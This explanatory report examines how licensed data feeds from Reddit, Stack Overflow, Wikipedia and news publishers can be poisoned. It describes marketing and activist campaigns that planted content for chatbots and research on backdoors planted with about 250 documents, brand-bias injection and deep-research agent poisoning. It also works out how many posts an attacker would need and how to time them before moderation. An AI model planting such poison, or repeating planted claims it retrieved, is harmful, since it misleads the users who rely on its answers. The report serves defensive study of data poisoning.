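# Protecting licensed training-data feeds from poisoning and manipulation

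## What is a licensed data feed, and who can write into it?

A large language model is a program that learns which words tend to follow which from an enormous quantity of text, then uses what it learned to produce new text. The companies that train such models (labs, for short) at first took most of that text from the open web without paying. Since about 2023 they have also been buying it. Reddit, the discussion site, sells Google and OpenAI access to what its users write. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and many news publishers have made similar agreements.

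A licensed data feed is an ongoing, contracted delivery of new and changed content from a platform of this sort to a lab. The lab signs its contract with the platform, but neither company has met the people who write the content. Most of the risk comes from the delivery being ongoing. An old archive contains text that people wrote before they knew who would buy it, but a feed keeps collecting new posts, so anyone who can post on the platform today may be able to get text into next year's training data.

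### How a model learns, and where a feed comes in

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, the procedure lowers

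L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the training text. The formula has no term for truth, authorship or motive. An honest product review and a paid one with the same wording push the weights in exactly the same direction. If a lab wants to trust some authors more than others, it has to do so beforehand, when it picks the texts and decides how often to repeat them.

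When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of its filtered web crawl. A sentence planted in Wikipedia therefore got roughly eight times the exposure of the same sentence on an ordinary web page.

Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The lab uses far less text than in pretraining and chooses it more carefully. This data includes sample answers to imitate, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and tasks with a checkable result. A Stack Overflow question with its accepted answer can serve as a sample answer, and two answers with different vote counts can serve as a marked pair. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic built such pairs from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes and from reverted Wikipedia edits. Votes used this way become training data, so a person who can buy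 votes can influence the model without writing any text.

In retrieval, the system looks up pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer, without changing the model's weights. If a platform deletes a false post, the next lookup may no longer find it, whereas a model that trained on the post keeps whatever it learned. A lab may use one feed for both purposes, which makes public statements about these deals hard to interpret. On Reddit's February 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked how Google and OpenAI were using the data. Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, replied that Reddit was the most cited source in AI answers, according to the analytics firm Profound. Citations are evidence of retrieval, but outsiders can infer very little from them about how much Reddit text goes into pretraining.

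### The deals and what they cost

Reddit's data-licensing deals have the best public record because the company listed its shares in 2024 and must report its revenue. 404 Media reported that, according to the listing filing, Reddit had already signed licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. It also cited a Reuters report that Google would pay $60 million a year. OpenAI's agreement followed in May 2024, at an undisclosed price.

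Reddit's "other revenue", which includes licensing, rose from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025, according to *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its 2025 accounts. The same note shows that at the end of 2025 Reddit still had $143.7 million to earn under contracts of more than a year, mostly content licences. It expected to earn $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027, which is about two and a half months of revenue at the 2026 rate. Most of the licences in force at the end of 2025 therefore probably run out around early 2027, unless the parties extend them.

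It is unclear whether they will. Huffman told investors in February that relations with both labs were very healthy and that the conversation was moving from a plain business deal towards a "product partnership". International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) attributes a fall in Reddit's shares on 22 July to reports that it would not extend Google's permission to train on its content; other outlets reported only that Reddit was considering this. Eight days later, Reddit presented its quarterly results with no new licence to announce, and Huffman declined to discuss the status of any, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). The shares lost 21 per cent the next day.

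Part of the disagreement seems to be over what Reddit should get in return. The Straits Times reported that Reddit's executives want chatbots to cite Reddit as the source of an answer and send the user there. Only retrieval can do that dependably, because a model can't reliably point back to a thread it was trained on in pretraining. A renewed deal might therefore focus more on retrieval than the 2024 contracts did.

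Licensing still brings in only a small share of Reddit's revenue. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports other revenue of $48 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 35 per cent, out of a total of $895 million. Contracts from before 2026 account for perhaps $30 million of that $48 million. The rest could come from subscriptions, shorter contracts or new licences, which the published figure does not separate. About 95 per cent of the company's revenue comes from advertisers, which may limit how much it would spend on cleaning a feed for the labs' benefit.

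The other platforms disclose less. Stack Overflow announced agreements with Google and then OpenAI in the first half of 2024 without disclosing prices. Some users protested the OpenAI deal by deleting or defacing their old answers, and the site restored the text and suspended accounts. The episode shows that even an author with a long, honest record can change what a feed carries.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service of the foundation behind Wikipedia, sells text that anyone may copy for free under an open licence. Customers pay for the delivery, which comes as single articles on request, periodic snapshots (copies of the whole collection at one moment) or a live stream of edits. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers.

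News publishers get the highest prices relative to the amount of text. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI under a 2024 agreement, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. The *Journal* also reported that Amazon's 2025 licence with *The New York Times* was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. Employees and commissioned writers produce most of this text and editors check it, so it is much harder for an outsider to add text to the feed. Outsiders are more likely to do so through press releases, syndicated copy, sponsored articles and reader comments, if the feed includes them.

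### One comment, from the keyboard to the model

Someone who wants to recommend a brand of water filter in a Reddit discussion about kitchens needs little more than an account. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft of its prospectus, describes a place where anyone in the world can join a community, and Huffman's accompanying letter praises the freedom to stay anonymous. That freedom is valuable to a person asking how to stop drinking, but for a lab it means that the name on a comment identifies only an account, and one person may run fifty accounts.

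The comment usually appears at once, unless an automatic filter holds it back. Other users vote it up or down. Volunteers moderate the site's more than 100,000 communities and may remove the comment under rules that vary by community. A busy forum may have someone on watch at all hours, while a small one may go unattended for days. In his letter, Huffman presents this arrangement as a strength, saying Reddit has enough confidence in its users that it "can mostly stay out of the way".

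When they announced their deals, Google and OpenAI both said they would get Reddit's content through its Data API, which lets one company's computers request structured records from another's. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders do not know exactly which fields each lab receives. Reddit's ordinary interface for developers returns a comment's text, account name, community, posting time and score (upvotes minus downvotes), and shows whether the author has edited it.

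When a comment leaves the platform, its text is complete, but most of the votes and moderation decisions on it are still to come. A one-minute-old comment has a single vote, which Reddit adds automatically for the author. By the next evening it may have four hundred, or a moderator may have removed it as an advertisement. The lab therefore needs a second feed of new scores, edits and deletions, and has to match each update to the copy it already holds. If a deletion notice is lost, the lab keeps text that the platform has rejected.

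The lab stores the raw records, then runs software that removes duplicates, personal details and text that scores badly on some measure of quality, and flattens the discussion into plain prose. Much of the metadata is dropped at this stage. Filters can use a comment's score or the age of the account, but in ordinary pretraining the model sees mainly the words. The lab then fixes a version of the training set, and a training run that may last for months reads from it. The lab can honour a deletion by removing a row from a table only before training, because afterwards the comment has already changed the weights, in combination with trillions of other tokens.

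Answering a question about user numbers in February, Huffman said that Reddit removes anything it believes to be a bot before it shares anything. He seems to have meant the audience figures, so the remark shouldn't be taken as a promise that Reddit removes automated accounts' posts from the text it delivers to Google or OpenAI.

### How a feed differs from a crawl

A web crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. Anyone who can put up a website can publish text for it to copy. An attacker can also buy an expired web address that is still on a list of training sources, or set up a server that sends the crawler different text from what human visitors see. Page owners don't notify the crawler's operator when they take a page down, and the dates and authors the crawler records are guesses based on the page's layout.

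A feed removes several of these openings. The lab connects to a known sender and can check its credentials, so a stranger cannot easily pose as Reddit. The feed can also supply votes, timestamps and deletions as structured data. If the lab finds suspect content, it can ask the licensor to search its logs for related accounts. The licensor has signed a contract and may have made promises about quality, whereas the owner of a crawled website owes the lab nothing.

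None of this verifies who wrote the water-filter comment. Authentication establishes that Reddit sent the record, but whether the writer owns the filter, sells it or is a program remains as uncertain as it was on the public page. The feed may even help an attacker in one respect, because companies announce these deals. A person who wants to influence Google's models knows which site to post on, and can reasonably guess that a lab paying $60 million a year will use what it buys. With a crawl, they have no such assurance about any single page.

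AI companies may be starting to get less data from scraping and more from licensed feeds. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reported that Reddit planned to test letting only logged-in users read the site from the fourth quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its content. If Reddit makes this change permanent, crawlers will collect less of its content and the paid feed will matter more. The change would barely affect who can write on Reddit, since posting already requires an account.

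### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A mistaken answer on Stack Overflow may do harm, but it is not poisoning if its author was not trying to influence a model.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger can be any text or pattern, such as an odd string of characters, a product name or a date. For example, a model might write sound code but add a security hole whenever the request mentions one obscure software library. Ordinary testing would miss this, because testers would have no reason to mention the library. Poisoning does not need a trigger. Someone who wants a model to prefer a certain brand would want it to do so all the time.

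Research on poisoning often uses two measurements. The poison rate is the share of training tokens that comes from poisoned documents. For example, a thousand planted comments of 100 tokens each, in a training set of ten trillion tokens, give a poison rate of one in a hundred million. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wanted in tests where the trigger is present. This rate means little unless it is compared with how often the model does the same thing without the trigger. If a model writes insecure code in 30 per cent of cases with or without the trigger, that result is not evidence of a backdoor.

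### Who might do it

Most security research focuses on outsiders with a specific aim. Such an attacker wants the model to behave in a particular way, perhaps only in one situation, and may need only a small number of posts to achieve this. Each post can be fluent, stay on topic and look harmless to a human reader, so a filter for bad writing will pass it. Better defences involve searching for unusual repeated patterns, giving moderators time to act, and testing the finished model for hidden behaviour.

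Promoters and propagandists post publicly and in large volumes. They want a model to recommend a product or repeat a political account of events, and every sympathetic post or vote helps them. Reddit is an obvious target. Jen Wong, its chief operating officer, told investors on the February call that the site has the best product recommendations and that these are also present in its partnerships with AI companies, which could encourage marketers to post there. Paid recommendations are hard to filter because they can be true, lawful and identical to what a satisfied customer would write. Detecting them depends on patterns across accounts, such as shared timing, shared phrasing and votes that arrive together, and the platform sees far more of these than the lab does.

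AI-generated spam can damage a data feed even when nobody intends to manipulate a model. Spammers may want clicks, or a respectable posting history for an account they plan to sell, but in bulk their repetitive and unreliable text displaces what people would have written. Filters for quality and duplication have a better chance against this kind of content, though the line between AI-assisted and automated posts is awkward to draw. Huffman distinguished between people who write with a chatbot's help, which he found annoying but human, and fully automatic accounts, which he wants off the site unless they are clearly labeled. Labels help with honest operators, but spammers have a strong incentive to leave them off.

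These outsiders all have to get past the platform's users and moderators, but an employee with access to the database could change a comment after it has passed moderation, inflate its score or alter its date. In November 2016 Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, admitted that he had secretly edited comments insulting him so that they appeared to insult a community's moderators instead. He meant it as a prank and apologised, but the case proves that such access existed and that a record from the genuine platform can differ from what the user wrote. Restricted permissions and logs that staff cannot rewrite are the natural defences, since better spam detection would not stop this kind of tampering.

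The last threat is a breach of the delivery system. An intruder who steals the platform's credentials, or gets into the storage where the lab keeps incoming files, can insert text that never appears on the public site, where users could downvote it or moderators could remove it. The lab can look for such text by comparing a sample of what it received with what the platform displays, and digital signatures can expose changes made in transit. Signatures don't help if the intruder, or a dishonest employee, altered the record before the platform signed it.

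## How does planted content get from a platform into a training set?

Journalists and researchers documented several campaigns to manipulate AI systems in 2025 and 2026. The people behind them opened accounts or set up websites and posted, and none seems to have needed a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It is harder to establish whether any model learned from the posts. Press reports use the word "poisoning" both when a chatbot looks up a false page to answer a question and when a model has been trained on the falsehood.

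Besides citations, timing is the best clue to whether an answer came from retrieval or training. A retrieved falsehood can appear within hours of being planted, but one learned in training takes months because the lab first has to finish and release the model. The clearest test is to ask again with the search tool switched off.

### The campaigns

r/biohackers is a Reddit community about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. In late May 2026 its moderators announced a ban on new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that some vendors sell on a grey market. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported the moderators' reason: companies selling these products had been posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up what they wrote. Marketers call the practice answer engine optimisation,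 or AEO.

For example, one Reddit user shared screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about cholesterol. After replies came in, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking for it. A moderator told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that the app's makers were probably behind the thread and had used bots for some of the comments. If a lab's software had screened the feed based on the early replies, it would have passed the post as a question about cholesterol before the edit turned it into an advertisement.

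The moderators were describing attempts to influence what AI search engines retrieve from Reddit. Their account is good evidence that companies are trying to do this, but it includes no measured change in any chatbot's answers and nothing about training.

Members of r/poisonai post absurdities in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group began in January 2026. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put it at 45,000 subscribers and quoted a headline saying that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. In June, members circulated a story that Vice President JD Vance had given Donald Trump rabies and that both men had died. By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo was repeating the story in its AI-written summaries, Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*.

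According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. WKNA49 had presented the joke as news. Tom's Guide described the site as an official news channel, while the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* called it a fake one and also listed Reddit posts among the summary's sources.

The answer came from retrieval. It had citations and appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death, and DuckDuckGo fixed it, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" its software. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. At least three of the models that Dellinger lists came out in 2025, before anyone had made up the story, so those models cannot have learned it in training. But because the story passed through WKNA49, a lab that removed every r/poisonai post from its Reddit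 feed could still collect the story from a web crawl.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a similar stunt, in which a journalist published a made-up ranking of himself as a great hot-dog eater and got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to repeat it within 24 hours. Despite the paper's title, the ranking did not reach these tools through training, because no lab collects text, trains a model on it and releases the model in a day.

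Some activists do target training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described their goal as feeding future systems bad information until they become less useful. The most organised attempt is Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and a crawler that follows the links collects a practically endless supply of code with deliberate errors. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) relayed a claim that the organisers work for large American AI companies, but reported no effect on any model. The method depends on a crawler following links, so it would have little effect on a licensed feed, which delivers the platform's own records.

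The Pravda network is the best-known case involving a state's interests. It consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. Because few people read them, researchers at the American Sunlight Project suggested in early 2025 that the real audience was AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots with false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some linked to the network's pages. Alyukov and colleagues, writing in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that August, found much lower rates. The four chatbots they tested repeated Russian disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to the network in 8 per cent, mostly on obscure questions that few reliable sites had covered. The links are evidence that chatbots retrieved the network's pages while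 answering. The articles have also been online long enough for crawlers to have collected them for training, but neither test could show whether this had happened.

The network's claims can also enter licensed content through Wikipedia. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted about 1,900 links to the network's sites from Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A volunteer who cites such a site in good faith adds its claim to an encyclopedia that labs copy, often more than once.

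The confirmed successes so far are all in retrieval, and none of these accounts shows planted text reaching the training data of a production model, meaning one that a lab has released for public use. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because labs do not publish their training sets, so outsiders have little to search.

### What one comment can do to retrieval

Deep-research agents are AI systems that split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how easily a stranger can get a recommendation into such a report. They had noticed that an agent's searches tend to return the same few pages however the user words the question. For example, a dozen differently worded questions about how to cancel a Comcast subscription keep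 bringing up the same Reddit threads. An attacker can run the searches to find those threads, then add a comment to one of the threads.

The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. To avoid posting anything false on the live web, they placed software between each agent and the search engine. Whenever a search result included the chosen page, the software added to it a sentence of about 13 words recommending something that does not exist. One sentence praised Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and Co-STORM then called it "highly recommended", citing a thread in r/austinfood.

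With one doctored page per topic, the searches returned that page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the agent, and the invented name appeared in 22 to 37 per cent of all reports. The abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent because it counts only the runs in which the doctored page came up. Doctoring three pages raised the share of all reports containing the name to between 33 and 46 per cent. Results varied widely by topic. STORM recommended the invented roadside-assistance company every time its searches returned the sentence, but it never recommended the invented cryptocurrency.

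These agents usually see only a snippet of a Reddit page, because Reddit blocks their requests for the rest. A lab with a licence could read the whole thread. In another experiment, which is closer to that situation, the team added about 130 words to the end of full threads. The added words made up at most 4 per cent of everything the agent read, but the invented name still appeared in 18 to 31 per cent of reports.

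After the trouble on the supplement forums became public, Zhang and colleagues also tried 460 questions adapted from similar communities. Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 46 of the reports, or 10 per cent.

The researchers assumed, without testing, that the comment would survive moderation. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and current models may be harder to manipulate. The team could not attack commercial agents without posting falsehoods publicly, so they only counted what those agents cite. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4 per cent (3 of 748) from OpenAI's equivalent, even though OpenAI pays for Reddit's content.

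Blocking user-written sites altogether stopped the attack and lowered an automatic quality score for Co-STORM's reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the team warns that the score poorly reflects the loss of first-hand experience. They also tried a filter for unnatural text, but it would have made matters worse because the planted sentences were more fluent than what real users write.

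### Reddit's reply

Triedman told 404 Media that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies", meaning they depend on the judgement of Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors. Reddit says it has done this work for 20 years. "Before there was AI slop, there was just slop," a spokesperson told Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. Reddit now uses language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour and plans to ask suspicious accounts that appear automated to prove that a human runs them.

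The spokesperson said recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day, had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20 per cent. No time period is given for the 25,000, so it could cover a week or a year. A 20 per cent cut still leaves users seeing four-fifths as much spam as before.

The larger difficulty for a lab is that Reddit measures spam by views, so its figures improve most when it catches spam that many people would have seen. A comment at the bottom of an inactive thread adds almost nothing to human exposure, but unless the lab filters by score, it enters the training set just as a comment with a million readers does. Labs would need to know what share of planted comments is still present when the feed delivers them, and Reddit has not given a figure for that.

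### The odds of reaching a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the corresponding odds for the open web. They imagined an attacker who uses software to leave comments on as many websites as possible, without knowing which pages a lab will use. The inclusion probability, the chance that a planted item is still present in the final training set, is then the product of three chances:

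P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes filtering)

To estimate the chance that a page accepts comments, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many labs train on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. This figure overstates the attacker's opportunity, because a larger count of pages with comments found that fewer than a quarter let people post without an account.

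Next, the team replaced real comments in the stored pages with planted ones, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the software that turns a web page into plain text. This software removes menus and other clutter, and sometimes removes comments too, but it kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

Filtering removed far more. The team used the published filters behind Dolma 3, the training set for the open Olmo model family. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. A filter that keeps only English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what remained, so 5.5 per cent of the pages survived all three steps. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent, so the planted text had little effect on the filtering. The filters judge the whole page, so a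 planted comment is kept or removed along with the article above it. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments repeatedly using feedback from the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that around 250 poisoned documents can install a simple backdoor. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 through. The software would find a comment section on only 3.4 per cent of those pages, so it would post about 6,300 comments.

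Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on automated advertising, which also puts a stranger's words on other people's pages, and found that this route failed completely. They found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because the adverts load only when a browser opens the page. Even in a full browser, most adverts sat in frames that the extraction software cannot read. The team left out sponsored articles, which publishers approve and print as ordinary text, and these remain a plausible way into a news feed.

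The researchers posted comments only on test copies of WordPress, so spam protection on live sites could lower the 0.13 per cent figure. Dolma 3 is also just one pipeline among many, and the figure may not apply to those of commercial labs, which keep theirs private.

### The same sum for a licensed feed

A licence removes the attacker's first two obstacles, because nearly every current Reddit thread accepts comments and the feed delivers each comment's text in its own field, so extraction software cannot lose it. The table repeats the calculation on that basis. The right-hand column is illustrative because nobody has published measurements from a real feed.

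| | Open web, from Graf and colleagues | Licensed feed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 100% |
| Comment is extracted | 71.9% | 100% |
| Page passes filtering | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Inclusion probability | 0.13% | 5.5% |
| Attempts needed for 250 survivors | about 190,000 | about 4,500 |
| Comments actually posted | about 6,300 | about 4,500 |

The feed looks about forty times easier to poison when measured by attempts, but the gap is small when measured by comments posted. The attacker mainly avoids having to search for places to post, which software can do with little effort.

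The 4,500 figure also leaves out moderation. If Reddit removes half of the planted comments before the lab fixes its training set, the attacker needs to post 9,000. If it removes 90%, the attacker needs 45,000, and if it removes 99%, 450,000. The attacker would also need accounts that Reddit has not banned, which take money or patience to get, whereas many blogs don't require an account. Good moderation could therefore make a licensed feed a harder target than the open web, but only if planted comments are removed before the lab takes its copy. An attacker who knows when that will happen can post just beforehand, a tactic known as frontrunning.

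The 5.5 per cent survival rate may not apply to a licensed feed. Much of what the filters removed was text in other languages, and almost everything on an English-language forum would pass the language filter. Without that filter, survival rises to 13.6 per cent and the attacker needs only about 1,800 posts. A lab may also filter a source more lightly when it has paid for it, or repeat it several times in training. Other differences favour the lab. If it treats each comment as a separate document, a 37-word comment may be too short to pass, and it no longer has a respectable article around it. The lab can also use comment scores, which a web crawl often lacks, to drop low-scoring comments.

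The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment also differ from the text Graf and colleagues studied. Each document contained a trigger followed by several hundred tokens of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues measured the survival of short, fluent questions and answers. Nobody has shown that 250 Reddit comments of ordinary length would install a backdoor.

### When the lab rewrites the text

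Some labs now use a language model to rephrase web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by prompting GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed most planted content that depended on exact characters. Strings of random symbols, meant to teach a model to answer with nonsense, survived in 1.2 per cent of documents. A trigger for unlocking harmful answers survived in 6.7 per cent, although the harmful content beside it survived in 70 per cent. Claims that one brand is better than another survived 65.3 per cent of the time.

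With rewriting, someone planting a trigger of this kind would need about fifteen times as many posts, while a marketer would need only about 1.5 times as many. Rewriting may even help the marketer, because it puts the claim in the even tone of an encyclopedia and removes clumsy phrasing that might have given it away.

### What the planted text did to models

Graf and colleagues trained their own models to see whether surviving text would change them. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair, all favouring one side. They mixed 40 from each set into the training text, repeating them as needed, and kept the other 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of training tokens.

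The test compares the probability a model gives to an answer favouring one brand, such as Citroën, with the probability it gives to the same answer with the brand names swapped. Models trained without the planted text gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand 51 to 57 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate, before and after post-training.

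| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

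At the highest poison rate, every base model moved by about 20 points. At the lowest rate, larger models moved more, possibly because they were trained on more text. The team gave each model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the same poison rate meant more planted text for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 per cent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent were both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens, and they moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. Other cells in the table show a similar pattern. The amount of planted text seems to predict the shift better than its share of the training text.

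Suppose a commercial lab trains on ten trillion tokens and each planted comment contains about 50. If the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the training data, a rate of 0.001 per cent requires two million surviving comments, and at 5.5 per cent survival the attacker must post 36 million. If success depends on the amount of poison instead, about 5,600 surviving comments might be enough, which would take roughly 100,000 posts. A determined marketing firm could conceivably manage that. But the largest model in the experiment is tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for models hundreds of times its size.

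Most of the effect faded after the researchers post-trained each model on examples of safe and helpful conversation that contained no planted text. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from noise. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of Souly's co-authors, likewise told Fortune (2025) of preliminary evidence that further training on curated, clean data weakens what earlier data introduced.

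The format of the planted text affected how much of the shift remained after post-training. The figures in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Text with "Q" and "A" labels left shifts of 2 to 3 points in the two largest models. Plain text with no labels, the closest to an ordinary comment, left no measurable shift. Forum threads often begin with a question and continue with answers, so a lab that adds "Q" and "A" labels when it formats a feed may make planted comments more effective.

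The fading also depended on clean post-training data. A lab that draws its post-training examples from the same feed may reintroduce the planted claims at the stage that mostly removed them in this experiment.

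## How little poisoned data changes a model?

The estimate that an attacker would need about 4,500 comments to poison a licensed feed assumes that 250 surviving documents are enough. Before late 2025, researchers usually measured attacks by the percentage of the training data an attacker controlled. Yiming Zhang and colleagues' *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) set the usual reference point of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect after clean post-training, the exception being a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

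A figure of 0.1 per cent is reassuring to a lab with a great deal of data, because in a training set of ten trillion tokens it amounts to ten billion tokens, or 200 million comments of 50 tokens each. No stranger could post that many unnoticed. But Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given percentage always meant the same number of documents. Their results could not show whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows.

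### Counting documents instead

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and the amount of training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

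The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, with different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended, whereas a backdoor for harmful answers can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse them.

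Their measure was perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. For a passage of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means roughly that each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The team had every model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly broken down at that level.

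With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The percentage of poisoned text did not decide the outcome, because the 13-billion-parameter model would then have needed over twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest one.

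The minimum may be well below 250 documents. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show the two largest models starting to break down after training on only 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The team trained no models with totals between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be anywhere in that range. The minimum also applies only to this backdoor and these training settings.

### Why scattered poison works better

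In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Again, success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the rate made little difference.

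The number of poisoned samples in each batch did make some difference. When the team put more into each batch, the attack needed more in total. Training software adjusts the model's weights once per batch, and a batch here held 1,024 samples. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Fifty poisoned samples contribute to only one adjustment if they are all in the same batch, but to fifty if each is in a different batch.

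In the most concentrated version, where every sample in each batch was poisoned, the backdoor took about four batches to work, or roughly 4,100 samples. A stranger posting to a feed would not need the extra samples that this concentration required, because labs normally shuffle their training text, which would spread planted comments thinly even if the attacker hadn't planned it.

The team also tried poisoning the model early, midway and very late in its training, with the learning rate held constant. Four batches were enough each time. The clean text the model had already trained on gave it no measurable protection.

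### What clean training removes

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In the Pythia experiments, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further training, so if a thousand clean batches lowered it by ten points, lowering it by another ten would take several thousand more. A model trained on five poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch schedule still showed the backdoor some of the time when the schedule ended.

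The same clean training made the backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but further training on clean text quickly stopped this. A tester guessing at triggers would then see no sign of the backdoor after a close guess, so poison added early in training may be harder to find than poison added late.

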